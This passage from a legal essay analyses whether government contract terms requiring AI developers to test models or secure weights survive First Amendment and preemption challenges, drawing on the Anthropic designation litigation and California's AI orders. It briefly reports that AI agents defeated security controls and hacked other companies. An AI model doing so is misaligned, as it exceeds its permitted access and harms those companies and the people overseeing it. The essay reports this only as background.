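The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the brief for the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Lawfare describes a related government argument that hidden guardrails reflecting a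 company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

These are good reasons for the department not to rely on Claude. They also support keeping it out of contractors' military work, since a contractor's system could fail the same way as the department's own. They do not support a ban at civilian agencies or an order to companies about their private business.

Neither ruling depends on the argument that a model's built-in limits are themselves expression. Developers could base that argument on *303 Creative*, a 2023 case about a web designer.

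### What refusing a safety condition would risk

The same rules would apply to a developer that refuses to adopt a safety practice. If it rejects Clause A's duty to test its model, the agency can buy from a competitor under either ruling, however strongly the developer has criticized the requirement.

The developer's position would be different if the agency also told other contractors to drop it. The agency might cite section 4713, but refusing a test does not obviously "manipulate" a product, even on Katsas's broad reading. Refusing Clause B's requirement to secure model weights is closer to conduct the statute covers. The risk can come from any person, and an intruder who can reach poorly protected weights might alter them as well as copy them. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures may not protect the developer much, because Katsas allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break"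 without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

A developer that suspects retaliation would benefit most from a comparison with a company that quietly refused the same term. If the agency merely declined to buy from the quiet company but blacklisted the outspoken one, the refusal alone cannot explain the blacklisting. Neither court had such a comparison. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

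The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would not help an agency that excluded a developer for rejecting Clause D, the policy in favor of AI regulation. The term in Anthropic's case governed how the military could use a product, whereas Clause D requires a developer to express an opinion, so a developer that refuses it is exercising the right not to speak. The agency could still lose even if it truthfully said that it acted because of the refusal, because *Alliance for Open Society* bars the demand itself.

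### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's decision. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials filed a brief in support, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

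Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by early December 2026. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading of the statute, it can set the designation aside without deciding whether the department retaliated.

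The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit in April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit would also review Lin's August judgment, which contains a much fuller account of the facts than the March order. Unlike the D.C. Circuit, it could consider the government-wide ban and the order to private companies together with a designation.

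## Public computing, federal land and state contracts, 2023 to 2026

The Department of War was Anthropic's customer. Governments also supply resources that AI researchers and companies need, chiefly computing time and land, and can attach safety terms to those too.

### Who gets free computing, and on what terms

The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, as an executive order signed by President Biden the previous October had directed. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, but the pilot continued. It gives researchers and teachers at American institutions free time on public supercomputers, along with models, data and cloud computing that companies donate. Universities, nonprofits, public bodies and small companies that hold federal research grants can apply. The large AI developers take part mainly as donors.

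In its first call for projects, the foundation asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as better ways to test models. A government can promote safety by choosing research topics this way, without imposing any safety duty on the people it supports. Users have only light duties, which are to spend their computing time on the project they proposed, follow the rules of whoever runs the machine, and report their results. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department run a separate part of the pilot for sensitive data, with stricter security.

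The Energy Department sets a clearer publication term for its own supercomputers. Users generally pay nothing if they intend to publish their results in the open scientific literature. A company that wants to keep its results private can also get computing time, but it pays the full cost.

In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to build a larger program, the Genesis Mission, around those machines. The program is meant to combine federal computers, scientific data and AI models in one platform to work on problems such as fusion energy and critical materials. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under Trump's order, the department must vet outside users and hold them to cybersecurity standards and to the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. It must also settle who owns any resulting inventions.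 The order does not require partners to test their own models for dangerous capabilities.

California planned its own public computing cluster, CalCompute. SB 53, enacted in 2025, provides for a consortium to design it. The statute, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, calls for the cluster to advance "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI and preferably to be set up within the University of California. It leaves the choice of users and the terms of use to a report due by January 1, 2027. The CalCompute provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

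The legislature has not done so. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026, and that an independent group then formed a consortium after getting approval from the Government Operations Agency. CalCompute therefore has no users yet, so nobody has had to accept any terms.

In November 2026 the agency proposed that independent researchers use the cluster to test advanced models for safety. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verification organizations would help fund the cluster, so developers would be paying for the machines instead of receiving time on them. The surcharge would be a mandate that developers could not avoid by declining a benefit.

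### A subsidy for the user's speech or a government project

How much the government may control what users write depends largely on whose project the computing supports. A researcher who uses the National AI Research Resource proposes a question, does the work and publishes under their own name. This resembles the student publications program in *Rosenberger*, where public money paid for private speech. The National Science Foundation still has to judge the content of proposals to choose among applicants, as the National Endowment for the Arts did in *Finley*. But it would have trouble defending a refusal to give computing time to a qualified researcher for having argued that AI risks are exaggerated, or a ban on publishing results that embarrassed a federal agency.

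The Genesis Mission is closer to a government project. Officials pick the problems and supply much of the data, so they can direct the work and keep classified results secret. *Rust* gives them broad authority to define such a program. That authority does not make everything a partner writes government speech. A university physicist who publishes a paper from the project is still speaking as a physicist, and after *Velazquez* the department could not easily claim the paper's conclusions as its own message.

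Many programs serve both state projects and outside researchers. If CalCompute reserved some time for state projects and lent the rest to outside researchers, a court would have to look at the particular allocation. If the University of California ran the cluster, users could also cite the warning in *Rust* that the government has less power to attach speech conditions to university funding.

The Energy Department's publication term requires users to speak, but it is easy to defend under either description. The user decides what the paper says, the duty covers only work done on the public machine, and users can avoid it by paying a known price. If the computing time costs $200,000, a company that keeps its results secret pays that amount, and one that publishes pays nothing. The first company loses only the subsidy for that project, much as the charity in *Regan* lost only the use of tax-deductible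 gifts for lobbying.

Security rules for a shared machine are even easier to defend, because they mostly regulate conduct and protect other users' data. In the library case, the Supreme Court upheld internet filters, which are a more intrusive technical safeguard.

A harder problem arises when a developer trains a model on a public machine, because the model outlasts the computing time. A duty to test the model before release applies to something public money helped make, but the developer may then improve the model for years with private money. If the duty covers every later version, the public contribution becomes a shrinking share of what the government is regulating. An agency can reduce this problem by stating when the duty ends and which versions it covers.

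### Data centers on federal land

In his last week in office, Biden offered developers a much larger benefit. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build data centers for the most advanced AI. Some of the new capacity would go to small businesses and startups, according to the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025). The developers would pay for construction and supply enough clean power to run the data centers.

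The leases were also to include safety terms requiring companies to follow security standards for the site, its equipment and any model weights they developed or stored there. Companies would also have to sign agreements with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute allowing it to evaluate the models for national security risks. The security requirement closely matches Clause B of the example contract. The evaluation requirement serves the same purpose as Clause A, except that the government would take part in the testing.

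These terms applied to the site and the work done there. A developer that trained one model on federal land and another in a private data center would have had to open only the first to evaluation. But a site of this size could well produce the developer's main commercial model, sold to everyone. The developer could not have argued that the government should test only its own copy, because the government was helping to produce the model rather than buying a copy.

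That gives the government a reasonable claim that the model was inside the program, though it provided land rather than money. The developer could also have built elsewhere, though it would have had to search longer for power and permits. The Supreme Court's stricter test for conditions on building permits, from *Nollan* and *Koontz*, would probably not have applied, because it concerns owners who need permission to use their own land, and these companies would have been tenants on government land.

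Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, before any court had to rule on it. The revocation is in section 4 of his order on data center permits (AGORA, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*). Trump's order kept the offer of federal land and added possible loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output, but it dropped the terms on model weights and evaluation. Later that month the Energy Department named four sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

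Biden's terms lasted six months because a president had written them and the next could withdraw them. A future president could put similar terms into new leases, but would find it hard to add them to leases companies had already signed. A thirty-year lease could therefore keep its safety terms, or go without them, through several administrations.

### California's purchasing terms

States also buy AI, and California's terms are among the most developed. Since 2025, bidders have had to disclose in writing if they will supply generative AI, or use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The state may disqualify a bidder that fails to disclose this and may reject a bid that carries too much risk, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements*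 (2025).

The state can also add special terms to the contract. The California Department of Technology's *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require a vendor to track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the system's output over time, and to share its measurements and the output when the state asks. They also let the state audit the quality of the training data. Another version, the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI Special Provisions*, gives the state reasonable access to security logs. All of these duties, like the main duties in the federal GSA clause, concern the system the state is paying for.

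California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026, less than four weeks after the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against misuse of their technology. The misuses it lists are illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including through surveillance. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or the theft of model weights.

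The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order legally modest in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), and the order's text supports that description. Newsom asked for recommendations, and the certifications "may" then be added to state contracts where existing purchasing law allows. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* gives July 28 as the due date for the recommendations. The departments do not appear to have published them by early December.

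The state has yet to write the wording that will determine whether vendors must only explain their policies or must have policies the state accepts. An explanation gives the buyer information, but accepting only certain policies would require a vendor without one to change how it runs its business, perhaps for every customer. The governor's office said in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) that the new process would vet companies partly on their answers, so a vendor could lose the contract because of a weak explanation.

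The item on bias could also expose vendors to conflicting demands from California and the federal government. California wants companies to explain how they reduce harmful bias in their models, while Trump's neutrality order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. A vendor could give each government a version of its model with different instructions, but it would have more trouble signing two statements about a single company-wide policy, particularly if officials on each side treat the other's preferred policy as a violation.

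Newsom's order also responds to the use of supply chain designations. It has the state's chief information security officer review any new federal designation and, if it is improper, has the purchasing departments help state agencies keep buying from the company. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers Anthropic, whose designation came before the order. StateScoop reports that Newsom still announced a contract with Anthropic in June that gives state agencies access to Claude at half price.

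By the fall Newsom was pursuing mandates. In September, after reports that AI agents had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, he used *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) to ask for advice on requiring large developers to host independent auditors in their laboratories and build a verified "kill switch" for their models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and power to order an emergency shutdown.

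A purchasing clause could hardly achieve this, because a developer that objected could stop selling to the state. But the two approaches can support each other. If a California testing mandate survives a First Amendment challenge, then under *FAIR* the same duty in a state contract does too.

### When a state stops acting as a buyer

The First Amendment limits states and cities as it limits federal agencies, which is why Umbehr could sue county officials. Unlike federal agencies, states are also limited by preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Even where Congress has preempted state regulation, a state can usually still make ordinary decisions as a buyer, but it may not use its purchasing to regulate.

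The Supreme Court applied this rule against Wisconsin in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). The state refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law in three separate cases within five years. The Court unanimously rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, because the ban punished companies for their labor records regardless of what they sold, and Congress had assigned labor law enforcement to a federal board.

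In the *Boston Harbor* case of 1993, the Court unanimously held that federal labor law did not stop a state agency from setting a contract condition that a private owner could set. The Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor had required every contractor on the job to accept a labor agreement that barred strikes. It wanted to finish one large project without interruption, and private builders use similar agreements for the same reason.

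Massachusetts lost the next major case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). The state had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was notorious for human rights abuses. Three months after the state law passed, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court unanimously held that the state law interfered with that arrangement, because the president could not offer Burma relief from sanctions that a state controlled. The Court reached this conclusion even though Massachusetts was deciding how to spend its own money.

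A state cannot always avoid preemption by limiting a rule to its own funds. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Court struck down a California law that barred employers from using state money to argue for or against unions but let them use private money. Under *Rust*, that limit would help defend the law against a free speech challenge. It did not prevent preemption, because California was pursuing a labor policy rather than trying to get better value from its spending.

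Lower courts often ask two questions from *Cardinal Towing*, a 1999 federal appeals decision about a Texas city's towing contract. Does the rule reflect the government's own interest in buying efficiently, judged by what private buyers typically do? And is the rule narrow enough to show that the government was solving a particular problem of its own instead of promoting a general policy? The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treats a yes to either question as enough.

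Clauses A and B would do well under this test if a state used them, because they cover only the product, and private companies also want proof that the software they buy is safe and secure. The company-wide safety framework in Clause C is less certain. A careful private customer might ask how a supplier manages risk across its business, but would have little reason to make the supplier publish the answer. Clause D only promotes a general policy.

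Newsom's March order gives a challenger some useful evidence, because it describes public purchasing as one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior", which sounds like a regulator's aim. The trade journal The Government Contractor (2026) expects the terms to have broad effects on companies' AI policies nationally or globally, and a Bloomberg Government commentary is titled *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. But a wide effect does not make a buyer a regulator, since any customer of California's size influences what its suppliers offer to others. Judges should give more weight to what the terms require than to how the governor advertised them.

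One part of the order is closer to *Gould*. Newsom asked for reforms to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Like Wisconsin's ban, this would deny state business to lawbreakers regardless of what they sell. But Wisconsin was adding a penalty to a federal labor law that didn't allow states to add one, and no single federal scheme covers privacy and civil liberties in the same way.

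A state's decision to keep buying from a company the federal government has excluded looks legally safer. The two federal statutes used against Anthropic govern federal purchases, and the Department of War can still avoid Claude if a state buys it for its own offices.

Preemption also requires a conflicting federal law. Newsom complained in September that Congress had not acted on AI safety, and until it does, there is little federal law for California's AI terms to conflict with. An executive order alone does not normally preempt state law. *Gould* and *Crosby* will matter much more if Congress overrides state AI regulation, as Trump has asked it to.

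### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, the same day his budget office issued its neutrality memo. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The list was to include laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information.

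Trump's order asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws except on certain subjects, including how states buy and use AI themselves. The exception applies only to that draft. It does not stop the Commerce Department from listing a state purchasing rule as onerous or the task force from suing over one. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb therefore warned in *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) that some of California's new terms might be challenged as onerous.

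If Congress passed a statute with that exception, it could preempt SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework without affecting state contracts. California might then require the framework from companies that sell to it. Developers would argue that the state was reviving a preempted regulation as a contract term, and a court, guided by the older cases, would have to decide whether the term counted as purchasing under the exception. A requirement limited to the products California buys would have a fair chance of being upheld, but one covering all the developer's models would look much more like Wisconsin's ban.

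Trump also used federal money as leverage. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a program of about $42 billion to extend high-speed internet service. The administration's changes to the program left roughly half the money unspent on building networks. Under the December order, states with onerous AI laws are to lose their share of the remaining money as far as federal law allows. Trump also told agencies to consider making other discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to pass such laws or enforce existing ones.

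A state that challenges this condition is defending its power to make laws, not the freedom of expression that an AI developer defends when it challenges a contract term. The Supreme Court has never held that a state has First Amendment rights against the federal government. The Constitution does not let Congress order states to pass laws or to refrain from passing them, although Congress can preempt state laws by regulating private companies itself. The test for conditions on states therefore concerns the balance of power between the federal and state governments, each answerable to its own voters.

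The Court set out that test in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which concerned the drinking age. Congress must be spending for the general welfare, must state the condition clearly and must not induce the state to violate the Constitution. The condition must also relate to a federal interest in the program, and the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of certain highway funds, less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The Court called that mild encouragement and accepted that a higher drinking age was related to highway safety.

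The pressure was far greater in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and states that refused to take part could also lose all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Seven justices found this threat coercive. Chief Justice Roberts compared it to "a gun to the head" and explained that when the federal government forces a state to act, voters may blame state officials for a choice that federal officials made.

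The broadband condition would probably survive the coercion part of the test. California's entire allocation from the program is about $1.9 billion, to be spent over several years, and its budget for a single year exceeds $300 billion. Losing all of it would cost the state well below 1 percent of its budget over those years, a share much closer to the one at stake in *Dole* than to the one in *NFIB*.

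The government's case is weaker on relatedness and clarity. Trump argues in his order that conflicting state AI laws threaten applications that depend on fast networks, and therefore the program's purpose. The link is weak, because a family in rural California gets the same connection whether or not developers in San Francisco have to publish safety frameworks. Congress also did not mention AI laws when it created the program in 2021, so states that joined it had no warning of the condition.

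That silence also supports the states' best argument, that the president may not add a condition Congress did not authorize. Illinois and its allies won on similar grounds in July 2026, in their case about grants that no longer served the administration's "priorities". Congress could answer this argument by writing the AI condition into the broadband statute. States would then have to rely mainly on the relatedness requirement, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for failing it.

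## Testing and security conditions under the law of December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on a contract clause that requires a developer to test a model or guard its weights. Cases about other conditions suggest five questions for judging one:

1. Does the condition burden speech, or only conduct? A developer has little or no First Amendment argument against a rule that operates only on conduct.
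2. Could the government impose the same duty by law? If so, *FAIR* allows the condition.
3. Does the duty stay inside the program? The government has wide power to define what it is paying for, but it may not use the payment to control the developer's other speech.
4. Does the condition favor a viewpoint? If it does, a court may strike it down even inside the program, unless the speech is the government's own.
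5. What happens to a developer that refuses? If officials do more than withhold the benefit, the developer may have a retaliation claim even though the clause is valid.

A clause will usually survive a free speech challenge if it regulates only conduct, if a legislature could impose it directly, or if it applies only within the government program. In every case, it also matters whether the government is discriminating by viewpoint or punishing speech, because officials could enforce an otherwise lawful clause against only their critics. Apart from free speech, a federal agency needs legal authority to impose the clause, and a state must avoid preemption by federal law.

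### Testing and securing the model the agency buys

Clause A requires the developer to test the model it is selling for dangerous capabilities. Testers typically give a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and measure how far it gets. The test prompts are incidental to the testing, as the scheduling emails in *FAIR* were incidental to equal access. A developer might argue that the testing is all speech because the prompts and the model's responses are text, and might cite *Chiles*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat talk therapy as conduct just because Colorado called it medical treatment. But Colorado had stopped a counselor from expressing a view to her clients, and Clause A does not limit what the developer tells anyone. The developer can also keep the results on its own computers until some other clause requires a report.

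If testing is conduct, a legislature could order every developer to do it, so under *FAIR* an agency may require it in a contract. A judge who thought testing burdened some expression would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. That test allows a rule aimed at conduct to limit speech incidentally if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limits speech no more than that interest requires. Preventing cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons is plainly important, and testing a model does not change what it tells its users.

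Clause A also covers only what the agency is buying, so *Rust* would support it even if a court struck down a general testing law. The clause favors no viewpoint, because a model that can help attack a power grid is dangerous whatever the attacker's politics. The agency could lose that neutrality by adding a test for political opinions or by waiving the tests for companies whose executives it likes. Either change would raise the concern in *Finley* about using selection criteria to penalize disfavored views.

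A developer that refuses to test can lose the contract, and *Umbehr* does not protect it. The agency should limit the consequences to that contract to avoid an argument raised against the Department of War in Anthropic's case at the D.C. Circuit. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in a brief that the department had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracting. If an agency wants to exclude the developer from all federal work, it needs to use the ordinary procedures for barring a contractor, which include notice and a chance to respond.

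Clause B, on protecting the model's weights, is even easier to defend. The developer has to limit who can open the files, encrypt them and watch for unusual copying. None of that expresses anything, so *FAIR* allows the clause. The clause covers the product under contract, as *Rust* permits, and applies regardless of the developer's opinions. A developer that refuses is in the same position under *Umbehr* as one that refuses Clause A.

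Federal practice already includes similar duties. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration and the Department of War approved Claude in June 2025 for the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information. The department also tests each new version of Claude, with outside cloud companies taking part and without Anthropic's supervision. In court, Anthropic cited those tests as evidence that the department could find any hidden flaws.

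### Testing every model the company makes

If the developer makes a separate government version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, Clause A as written may leave its public model untested. The agency could still reasonably require tests of the government version's base model, because the two may share dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the agency instead demands tests of every model the developer makes. The agency is buying only a chatbot, but the developer also makes a music generator and a model that designs proteins. The testing requirement would therefore cover products outside the program.

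If testing is conduct, a company-wide duty to test should survive a First Amendment challenge, even for models that have nothing to do with the purchase. The condition in *FAIR* also reached well beyond the funded research, and the Court upheld it because Congress could have imposed the same requirement directly. A developer would cite *Alliance for Open Society*, but that case protects only a recipient's speech outside the program.

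The developer would do better to challenge the agency's authority to require these tests. Laws on government purchasing let agencies specify what they need, and an agency buying a chatbot has no obvious need for tests of a music generator. The agency has a better case for requiring tests of models that share weights with the chatbot, or that the developer plans to substitute for it during the contract. The protein model may well be the company's most dangerous product, which is a reason for a legislature to regulate such models but does not make it part of the purchase. A state would face the same difficulty under *Gould*, since a private customer would rarely pay for tests of products it does not use.

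### Government testing before public release

Another version of the clause bars the developer from releasing any new model to the public until a government body has tested it. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. If releasing a model counts as speech, this clause comes close to being a prior restraint.

The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish it online, but federal export rules required a license. A Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the rules were a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license on broad national security grounds, they faced no firm deadline once a case went to the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The full court withdrew the opinion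 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore does not bind any court, though its reasoning is still useful to developers.

The defects the court found in Bernstein's case suggest how to draft a safer clause. The clause could require the developer to give the testing body access 30 days before release, then let the developer release the model whatever the testers find. This would delay the release but give officials no veto. If the agency insists on a veto, it should define in advance the technical results that justify one, decide by a fixed date and allow a quick appeal to a court.

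Even the 30-day version affects customers who have nothing to do with the contract. The agency could protect its own systems by testing the model before delivery, so it would need another reason to delay the public release. It could argue that a dangerous public model might help someone attack government networks. That is a serious reason, but it would apply equally to a model from a company that sells nothing to the government. A judge might conclude that the agency was regulating the market through a contract. The condition's validity would then depend on whether a law requiring the same tests would be valid.

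### Securing all the company's facilities

Extending Clause B to all the company's facilities causes fewer constitutional problems, because installing locks and access controls is conduct wherever the developer does it. The agency also has a good practical argument that a thief who breaks into an office network may be able to reach the servers that hold the model's weights, so protecting the model requires securing the systems connected to it. The Defense Department already vets whole facilities before it lets a company handle classified work.

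That argument applies only to shared infrastructure, so it would not justify strict controls at a sales office with no connection to the weights. As with company-wide testing, though, imposing them there would raise a question about the agency's authority more than about free speech.

Free speech becomes an issue if the agency adds rules about employees, such as a security plan that forbids them to discuss the company's AI with journalists. An agency may protect passwords, network designs and classified facts, much as the CIA may enforce its secrecy agreements. But an engineer who tells a reporter that the company ignores its safety team is speaking about a public issue, and silencing that engineer does little to prevent theft. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying many federal employees for speeches and articles, even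 when these had nothing to do with their work. It held that a broad rule deterring speech in advance needs a stronger justification than a decision to discipline one employee. A secrecy rule limited to technical details would be much easier to defend than a ban on discussing the company's AI with journalists.

### Whether a model is speech

The analysis so far has treated a model as a product, but a developer can object that the model is itself expression, which would make it more like a book than a car. The closest court cases concern computer code, social media feeds and chatbots.

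The *Bernstein* panel protected source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The panel emphasized that it was not protecting all software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, an approach that usually leads to intermediate scrutiny.

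The program that trains a model is source code, but the model's weights are a long series of numbers that no engineer can read as an explanation, so weights are harder to protect under either case. A developer that publishes its weights has a better claim to protection, because other researchers study and modify them.

Such a developer would also have trouble with Clause B, because protecting a file from theft serves no purpose when anyone can download it. If the agency interpreted the clause to forbid publication, it would restrict what the developer shares with the public, and *Junger* would be relevant. The agency could avoid the problem by exempting open models from Clause B, or by buying a closed model if it needs secrecy.

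In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. It sent both cases back for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurrence quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

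The free speech group FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute and others applied *Moody* to AI in a brief in Anthropic's San Francisco case (FIRE 2026). They compared Anthropic's training to the work of human editors and argued that government can no more force a model to operate without safeguards than it can tell a newspaper which articles to print. Judge Rita Lin decided the case on retaliation and did not rule on Anthropic's arguments about content and viewpoint discrimination.

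Rulings since 2025 have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged intimate messages with a chatbot for months. Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she still let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* says a Georgia state court suggested that outputs could be expressive. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech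 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her opposition.

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's SB 976, which restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the decision for protecting a platform's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, a trained refusal would resemble blocking and might get more protection than an ordinary answer, which depends heavily on the user's request.

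Several commentators want broader protection. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let government decide which answers AI may give. EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticize the administration, and stresses that users have a right to receive information whether or not a machine can speak. The concern about censorship is convincing, and courts will probably protect at least some output for that reason.

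But protecting output would not make testing unconstitutional. Newspapers are fully protected and still have to obey fire codes and labor laws. Developers could answer that fire codes apply to everyone, while Clause A applies only to AI models. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. The government would reply that Clause A singles out models because they can do things newspapers cannot, such as break into computer networks. That reply is persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it would be much weaker if the agency tested only for opinions.

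### Training as an expressive work

Developers can draw an argument from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that does not depend on the legal status of a model's answers. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make custom wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and feared punishment under the state's antidiscrimination law. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not make her create expressive work with a message she rejected.

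Özden applies this reasoning to training in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, a guest post he wrote for Michael Dorf's blog while a law student at Cornell. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a long document on the values it wants Claude to have. It then uses the constitution to generate training examples and to rank Claude's possible answers. Researchers have to judge, for example, whether the model refuses too often or has become preachy.

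Özden argues that people at Anthropic express their values both when they write the constitution and when they train Claude on it. He considers the finished weights the expressive work, like Smith's website. He concludes that the government may not force a company to rewrite its constitution and train a model with values the company rejects. The FIRE brief relies more on the model's output. Özden argues that this theory might still let the government make a company retrain a model and hand over the weights, because the government would then be the one running the model.

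The facts about Claude fit this theory fairly well. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei as saying that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A company that trained a model only to predict stock prices could not make a similar claim. *303 Creative* helps less with what counts as expression, because Colorado had agreed that Smith's websites would be expressive, while a developer would have to prove that its model's weights are.

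Özden also assumes that Anthropic had to change Claude's constitution to satisfy the Department of War. But the two disputed limits were only contract terms, so the company might have been able to drop them without retraining Claude. Even then, Claude could have refused some of the department's work.

A more general difficulty is that Colorado's law regulated Smith, whereas an agency that orders a model is a customer. A couple may ask a designer for a website with any message, and the designer may decline. If an agency asks for a custom model and the developer declines, *303 Creative* does not obviously entitle the developer to the contract. The argument helps a developer more when officials try to change the model it sells to everyone, or punish the developer for declining. Özden accepts that Anthropic would still have to prove retaliation.

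### Measuring a model, adding refusals and removing them

How much these arguments affect a safety clause depends on what the clause does to the model. Clause A requires the developer to measure whether its model can help with an attack, but the developer can keep the same constitution, training and answers. Even if training is expression, the clause does not tell the developer what to express. Özden himself thinks duties such as incident reporting are content-neutral and should get only light review. If a company could comply with a neutral rule only by retraining its model's values, he would apply *O'Brien*.

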